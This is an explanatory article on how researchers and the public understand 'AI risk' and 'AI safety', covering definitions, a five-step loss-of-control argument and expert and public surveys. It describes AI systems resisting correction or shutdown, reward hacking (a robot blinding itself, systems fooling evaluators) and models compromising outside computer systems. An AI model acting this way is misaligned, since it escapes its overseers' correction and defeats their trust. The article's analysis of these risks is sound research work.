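# What the public and researchers mean by "AI risk" and "AI safety"

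## What researchers mean by AI risk and AI safety

"AI risk" refers broadly to the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do, and "AI safety" refers to the effort to prevent that harm. Both phrases spread from specialist writing into politics and the news around 2023, and neither has a settled scope. A parent and an alignment researcher may both agree with a politician who says "we need more AI safety", but they would write very different laws. The parent may think of a chatbot that gives a twelve-year-old advice on dieting, or of classmates sharing fake nude pictures. The alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is more likely to think of a future system that outwits its makers and that nobody can switch off.

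The alignment researcher belongs to the AI safety community, the researchers and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many AI researchers are outside this community. They work on subjects such as speech recognition or medical imaging and never study such harm.

### The basic terms

In the usual technical sense, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies helped shape. The report calls an AI system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. Neither definition mentions catastrophe, but under the first, someone who thinks a disaster is improbable may still rank it above everyday harms if it would be severe enough.

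Catastrophic risks are risks of large-scale harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, cite bioterrorism, cyberterrorism and autonomous warfare as examples from the literature. Existential risks are much more severe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that such an event would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. His later paper *Existential Risk* refers to "premature" extinction. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. Bostrom's definition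 also includes futures in which people survive, such as under a dictatorship that could never end, so a survey about "extinction" covers fewer outcomes than a survey about "existential risk".

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice. Alignment concerns the system's own aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether that party is developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that helps its user build a bomb is aligned with that user, and the danger is misuse. Control is the ability to adjust or halt a system that acts in unwanted ways. Uuk and colleagues argue that an aligned system will stay controllable, but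 people might also keep control of a misaligned one if the safeguards around it are strong enough.

For "loss of control" there are several definitions in circulation, and they set the bar at different heights.

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, speaks of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
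- Uuk and colleagues require only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.
- Bengio and colleagues require that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

If a developer cannot steer a system today but can shut it down tomorrow, Uuk and colleagues would count this as loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues would not. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also separated active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer check them. Members of the AI safety community usually mean the active kind when they just say "loss of control".

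Some researchers summarize their outlook as P(doom), the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in the AI safety community, and reached newspapers in 2023. People's figures can't be compared directly because they cover different outcomes and time periods and rest on different assumptions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A month later, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50%, assuming that someone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than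 any human.

### The argument for catastrophic risk

The argument that worries the AI safety community most is about loss of control. Put plainly, it has five steps:

1. AI systems become as good as people, and then better, at the work by which people keep charge of the world, such as planning, persuasion and writing software.
2. Developers turn these systems into agents, which take long sequences of actions towards a goal without anyone supervising each action.
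3. Some agents end up with goals that differ from what people wanted. Developers train AI systems on examples and rewards, and cannot fully predict what a system will learn from them.
4. An agent with such a goal resists correction. A system that someone has switched off or retrained will not reach its goal, whatever the goal is, so staying on, gathering resources and avoiding interference help with almost any objective.
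5. If the agent is capable enough, and has access to enough (power grids, banks, data centres), people cannot take control back and the damage reaches everyone.

Small cases of step 3 are easy to produce. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong lesson from good examples. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Here the reward itself was a poor measure of what people wanted.

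Researchers call the idea in step 4 instrumental convergence, and they often describe the resulting behaviour as "power-seeking". Uuk and colleagues warn that this is unrelated to political or economic ambition in the everyday sense. The argument does not depend on the machine having malice or feelings. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities that could matter for loss of control, including deception, and define each by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness.

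Critics reject different steps of this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, which denies step 1. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, which denies step 5. The direct evidence is also thin. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but comes mostly from artificial settings. They were not estimating how probable it is. Their evidence covers systems only up to the middle of 2025.

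In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had used basic techniques to compromise the computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents fall well short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but they resemble the early steps of the argument more closely than the example of the coin in a game does.

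### How the words changed

The earliest of the terms, "Friendly AI", sounds the least technical. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for a benevolent AI and set out design features for one. He wrote for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines the term as an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity, and gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of the "unFriendly" opposite. Some researchers now complain that the public pictures killer robots, but this introduction, one of the first popular explanations of their subject, used films about them as examples.

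The term "safety" came from engineering, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed the name "AI safety engineering" in 2011. In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the extinction argument to a wide readership. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) then set out a research agenda that many people in machine learning could accept whatever they thought of Bostrom. The paper defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

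- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects).
- Its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it switches off its own vision and sees none (reward hacking).
- It must decide whether a stray item is rubbish or somebody's phone, and it cannot ask every time (scalable oversight).
- It tries out mopping strategies, and one of them involves a wet mop and an electrical socket (safe exploration).
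- It carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The six researchers deliberately left extinction off this list. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to needless speculation. They also supported work on privacy, fairness and economic effects, but treated these as a separate class of problem. Their use of "AI safety" therefore included accidents short of catastrophe but excluded some other kinds of harm.

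The term "alignment" shifted the vocabulary back towards catastrophe. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the problem, says the foremost reason it exists is that misaligned powerful AIs may pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote this alongside an introduction by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo worries that humanity might become only the "second most powerful" species on Earth. He calls his field "AGI safety", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental work. Other researchers use "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably, and outsiders are unlikely to notice the switch.

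The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. No leaders from Meta signed. Dario Amodei and John Schulman signed, although the 2016 agenda they co-wrote had set the extreme scenarios aside.

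The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who fear an engineered pandemic and people who fear a system that nobody can shut down can both sign it. Its title is broader than its content, since "AI risk" there means only extinction. Newspapers printed the sentence, but the Center also acknowledged other dangers. The statement's preamble mentions a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", and the Center wrote in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms that people already feel.

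After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, which covers a wider range of risks. Its second and latest full edition lists eight kinds of risk from general-purpose AI, of which loss of control is one, and sorts them into three groups. Malicious use covers fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which arise from widespread use, cover jobs and human autonomy, including the effects of AI companions and the weakening of critical thinking.

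This list is shorter than the one in the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves broader concerns to other bodies such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. That panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The narrower scope reflects a division of labour and doesn't mean that bias is not a safety matter. Official documents also classify the same risk differently. The international report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, while the European code calls it a "systemic risk", where "systemic" refers to the scale of the harm.

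### Two conceptions of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini name the two coexisting uses of "AI safety" that came out of this history. The Safety conception covers all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, while the Catastrophic conception is mainly or only about large-scale catastrophe from future AI systems. A study of racial bias in face recognition counts as AI safety under the first conception but is at best marginal under the second. The same is true of most work on present harms, meaning harms that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as fraud, false information or job loss.

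Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety conception as the better one, but they also observe that many researchers would endorse it if asked and then use the other conception in their work. The way researchers sort papers suggests the same. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) separates "safety" from "ethics" papers by keyword, and its safety keywords include loss of control, power-seeking, self-replication and the shutdown problem. They also include robustness and distributional shift, which matter as much for a cleaning robot as for a superintelligence, so the boundary is blurrier in practice than the two definitions suggest.

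### Open questions, prompted questions and salience

Which meaning the public appears to have in mind depends heavily on how one asks. An open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets people answer in their own words. A prompted question, such as "How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction?", names the danger and asks for a rating. The same person can seem to have very different concerns depending on which question they are asked. Similarly, a homeowner who is asked what worries her about her house may mention the mortgage and the damp, but she will sincerely say yes if asked whether a fire would be serious.

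Her answers differ because of salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind unasked and how highly it ranks against other issues. Fire is a real concern for her, but it has low salience. Catastrophe from AI is highly salient for people who work on alignment because it is the subject of their daily work. A member of the public may rate the same catastrophe as worrying when a pollster brings it up but never raise it otherwise.

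A prompted question can introduce an idea that is then recorded as the respondent's opinion, particularly when agreeing requires nothing of them. An open question undercounts concerns because most people name only one or two, and people who don't mention extinction may still think it possible. So there is no contradiction if most respondents in one poll call extinction from AI a concern and hardly anyone in another mentions it.

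## Which experts hold the catastrophic meaning

Experts' answers depend on the question as much as the public's do. More than half of AI researchers say 5% or higher when a survey asks how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. But when a survey asks for their biggest worry, about one in thirty names such an outcome.

"Experts" is also a loose word. It covers at least the AI safety community, the much larger group of AI researchers in general, and the staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories that build the most capable systems. These groups overlap. For example, an alignment researcher at Anthropic belongs to all three.

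### What worries AI researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who wrote 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. The respondents worked in 92 countries, 77% of them at universities or research organisations.

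One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The UCL team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three of 51 labels. No single worry dominated, as this selection shows.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use by criminals or others | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
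| Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lost skills | 2.3% |

More researchers named hype as their main worry than named existential risk. One respondent, whose answer the team filed under malicious use, dismissed rogue superintelligences like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in the *Terminator* films. The respondent worried about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

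O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on long-term, speculative risks. But the 3% is low because related answers were counted under other labels: alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%. That is a generous upper limit, since some answers carried more than one label and some about alignment concerned ordinary decisions rather than catastrophe. Even by that count, nearly nine in ten researchers put some other kind of worry first.

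Researchers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) are more likely to worry about catastrophe, but the great majority of them name something else as their main worry. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who did not.

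### What probability researchers give to extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The survey asked for numerical answers, and many respondents received a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three wordings, and nobody saw more than one.

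- The probability that future AI advances cause this outcome: the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- The probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes it: median 10%, mean 19.4%.
- The probability that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years: median 5%, mean 14.4%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. In a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

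A researcher can sincerely give the headline answer in both surveys. Suppose she is asked for the probability of extinction and says 5%, which is a lot for an event that severe. When asked for her greatest worry, she may well name fake videos of politicians, because she has already seen them and thinks extinction probably won't happen.

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of the researchers it surveyed how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Two scenarios tied at 73%: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. Worsening inequality came next at 71%. This ranking resembles the UCL list much more than a debate about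 superintelligence, even though people usually cite the survey for its extinction figures.

O'Donovan and colleagues strongly criticize the AI Impacts method. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, that probabilities hide how uncertain and divided the field is, and that respondents could not frame the risks in their own way. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their complaint about framing has some merit, but they overlook the eleven scenarios. As for uncertainty and division, Grace and colleagues did publish the wide spread of answers.

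The complaint about forecasting is stronger, and Grace and colleagues concede much of it. They say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at prediction, and that small changes of wording changed the answers a lot. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to beat people at every task by 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The answers about extinction have a similar problem. The median probability of catastrophe from losing control of AI was twice the median for catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates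 were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

The 5% therefore suggests that a large part of the field does not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The AI Impacts paper asks about probabilities because governments and companies have to make decisions that depend on how AI develops, and the educated guesses of people who know the technology are among the little evidence they have. The paper came out before the UCL survey and does not discuss it, but the same reasoning counts against the survey's open question. An answer to "what one thing" doesn't show how likely or severe a person thinks the other dangers are. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That follows only if the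 worries people name most often are also the ones that deserve the most effort, which a survey of worries cannot establish.

The people who answered both surveys may also have been unrepresentative. AI Impacts offered $50, described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views, and got answers from 15% of the researchers it reached. The UCL team paid nothing, and the responses it analysed came from about 4% of those invited. Self-selection can strongly affect results on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event on existential risk asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

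Neither team asked researchers what they mean by "AI safety", so the evidence is indirect. Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research for their respondents as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, which matches the Safety conception. Their examples included work on long-term existential risks, and half of the respondents saw a version that also listed work on bias. About 70% wanted society to give such research a higher priority, and adding bias to the list made no significant difference. Researchers in general evidently did not object to a broad definition when given one.

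After reading a summary of the alignment problem, the central concern of the AI safety community, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

### Safety researchers and their colleagues

A much smaller survey can be used to compare safety researchers with others. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for five of the statements were as follows.

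| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

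The safety researchers' answers on the first three statements are far from those of academics and people in industry, who are close to the middle of the scale. The gap is widest on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The statement about turning AIs off conflicts with step 4 of the argument for catastrophic risk, in which an AI resists correction. But the column for safety researchers represents only about ten people, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge that also paid for the survey.

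All three groups agree on the last statement. Overall, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer may believe that people exaggerate the danger of a dam bursting and still expect dam builders to think about it.

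Field describes two outlooks behind these answers, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People with the first outlook tended to know less about the ideas of the AI safety community. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea in step 4, or had heard of it and no more. For scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%, and for the alignment problem itself it was 33%. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.)

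Based on this, Field suggests that doubts about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. There is some support for this. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about AI risks also seemed to give higher probabilities.

But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The fear may also come first, because people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Respondents also read a short text, in some cases a warning about advanced AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and their opinions hardly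 changed. Much of the unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation, since 43% of the same experts knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

The catastrophic argument also depends on AI becoming extremely capable, and many researchers doubted that current methods would achieve this. Field found that only 27% thought existing approaches could produce AGI. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. A researcher who knows the safety literature thoroughly could reject its conclusion because of this doubt alone.

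### AI researchers compared with the public

In the UCL survey, AI researchers and the UK public mostly chose the same dangers, which suggests that the catastrophic meaning does not belong to experts in general. The team reused a question from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, which let people choose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social contact among researchers.

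The two groups were much further apart on benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balance the risks, compared with 57% of the UK public. More than a third of the public saw no way AI could improve people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers were sampled worldwide and the public only in the UK, though UK-based researchers did not differ much from the others.

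American data show the same gap in optimism. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with more than 5,000 US adults, and its director of science and society research, Eileen Yam, discussed the findings with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses from AI, against 25% of experts. Nearly 80% of experts thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of the public said they did, so either the experts overestimated how often people use AI or the public failed to notice it. Both groups wanted more regulation. Wiblin, who counts himself among the insiders, said that he shares the public's worries about AI weakening people's abilities and relationships but would not put them at the top of his list. He doubted that many people in the AI industry would.

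Many researchers who expect large benefits from AI also see high risks. Bao, Calice and Brossard, whose 2025 study O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, was ambivalent, meaning they saw both as high. Only 21.2% of the public did. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, while sceptics made up 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public.

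### Staff of the leading laboratories

There is less evidence about the people who build the most advanced systems. "Industry" respondents in the other surveys are a poor substitute, because most companies that employ AI engineers are not trying to build AGI. In the UCL survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. Field's industry group, of about eighteen people, was the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated.

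The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they have endorsed the catastrophic meaning, at least in public. The critic So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that such leaders regularly admit a sizable chance of disaster. So8res also complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September 2026 whether he believed that AI could kill all humans. Executives' statements are a weak guide to what their employees think.

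Anthropic's survey of its own staff covered AI progress and work rather than catastrophic risk. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today.

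Among both laboratory staff and the public, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The groups differed in how far and how fast they thought AI would advance. If the same pattern held for catastrophe, laboratory staff would be more worried than other people mainly because they expect more powerful systems sooner. This is a guess, because the published findings do not cover extinction or loss of control.

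Of these surveys, only Anthropic's has answers from 2026. AI Impacts questioned its researchers in October 2023, UCL in the summer of 2024 and Pew later that year, all before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Such opinions can quickly become outdated. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task became thirteen years earlier. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about three. Some of those who set catastrophe aside because AGI seemed remote may have changed their minds since. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a March 2026 estimate from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who are not necessarily AI researchers. They put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible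 for about three of the five percentage points.

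## What people picture when they hear "AI"

Anyone who rates the risk of AI first has to decide what "AI" means, and pollsters rarely ask what they decided. Suppose a pollster asks two people how much harm AI is likely to do over the next twenty years, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana is a bookkeeper who uses a chatbot to draft emails. She remembers that it once made up a tax rule and that she caught the error within a minute, so she answers 3. Ben imagines a future system that runs power grids unsupervised for weeks. He answers 8 because he thinks a disaster, though unlikely, would be very severe.

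Ana's and Ben's answers are five points apart, but they may not disagree about anything. If someone described Ben's system to Ana, she might give it an 8 too, and Ben might give the chatbot a 3. Matching answers can also mislead. If Ana had recently read about a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, she might have answered 8, and the pollster would have recorded that she and Ben agreed, even though they were thinking of unrelated dangers.

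*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which reports on a two-wave survey, raises the possibility that respondents who worried about AI making decisions may have imagined an autonomous general intelligence rather than the statistical models in wide use. This is conjecture, but other researchers have asked people directly what they picture.

### Tools, brains and robots

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10%, brains another 10%, search engines 9%, and assistants and robots 8% each, with some of the robot answers mentioning the Terminator. Only 1% of people compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief. The question favoured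 everyday comparisons, though, because the researchers wanted a metaphor for how AI works, not for what it might do.

Over those months, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. People compared it more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. By the researchers' measures, the metaphors also made AI sound warmer and slightly less competent. A friendly helper that gets things wrong is very different from the system that worries alignment researchers, which is dangerous because it is so capable.

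People also leave out much of the AI they already use. *General attitudes toward AI*, published by the research group GovAI in 2019, reports a survey in which 2,000 Americans saw a list of ten technologies that all relied on AI or machine learning. Most of those asked about "AI" recognised it in social robots (64%), virtual assistants (63%) and driverless cars (56%), but most did not recognise it in Google Search, Netflix recommendations or Google Translate. One possible reason is the "AI effect", people's habit of no longer calling a technology AI once it is commonplace. Another is that some respondents weren't paying attention. If the AI effect is real, people soon stop crediting AI for its successful and harmless uses.

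### Effects on oneself and effects on society

By 2025, people usually pictured a chatbot. On 30 October that year, the firm Second Raven used a question from the polling company Ipsos to ask 500 US adults whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had thought of a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

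Overall, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed. The answers depended a lot on whose benefits and drawbacks people had considered. Among those who thought only of effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of the sample who had also considered society, only 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. This second group mentioned lost jobs most often, then privacy and surveillance. Several also mentioned false information or large companies keeping the gains. Second Raven does not list extinction or loss of control among their concerns.

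The firm overstates the contrast when it describes the two sets of answers as nearly opposite. Only about 180 people considered society, too few to tell 31% from 39% with any confidence, so they may have been evenly split. The difference between 62% and 31% is much too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, and someone who already disliked AI may have cited jobs or privacy to justify the answer. Talking to an AI may also have kept people thinking about chatbots. Second Raven also has a stake in the result, since it promotes AI interviews like its own as a remedy for misleading polls.

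Second Raven also believes it has explained why two polls from 2025 conflicted. Ipsos found Americans split 42% to 41% on whether AI products do more good than harm, while the Pew Research Center found 50% of Americans concerned about AI and 10% excited. But Second Raven did not ask Pew's question, and its own result of 50% to 20% is far from Ipsos's near tie. The Ipsos and Pew polls also offered different answer choices, which can affect the results as much as what people picture.

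### What wording changes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. It includes only surveys that recruited people at random. Opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up for, can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample the same question.

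How many people seemed to like AI depended heavily on the question's wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% said they were more concerned than excited and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

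Roser's title is slightly too sweeping, because the Ipsos question about products and services produced a tie in 2025. When Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society and offered "mixed" as an answer, most Americans chose it, and the rest leaned negative by 35% to 10%, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. People may answer as customers when asked about products and as citizens when asked about society. That would fit the Second Raven interviews, although the two Ipsos questions also differed in their answer options.

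Changes over time are harder to interpret. In 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. But as Roser points out in a note, Pew asked in 2021 about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these do things like recognising speech or pictures. In 2026, it asked only about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Some of the rise in concern may come from people judging a different thing, either because Pew dropped the explanation or because ChatGPT had come out in between.

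Replacing "AI" with another word sometimes doesn't noticeably change people's answers. In its 2019 survey, GovAI asked some people whether AI requires careful management, others whether robots do, and the rest whether "AI and robots" do. Overall, 82% agreed, and the differences between the three versions were small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence that people picture the same thing whichever word they hear. Almost everyone agrees that a powerful technology needs careful management, so a difference would be hard to detect.

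The same respondents, however, were less supportive of developing "high-level machine intelligence" than of developing "AI", by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. High-level machine intelligence roughly means machines that can do almost any human job. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, that varied only the name of a decision-making system, using terms such as "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

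*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the difference between Ana and Ben by varying what the AI could do. In its first experiment, 254 people read about a fictional assistant called Corion. Some read that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, and others read that it could not even turn itself on. They then rated how harmful AI in general might be. Those who read about the autonomous Corion gave ratings about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

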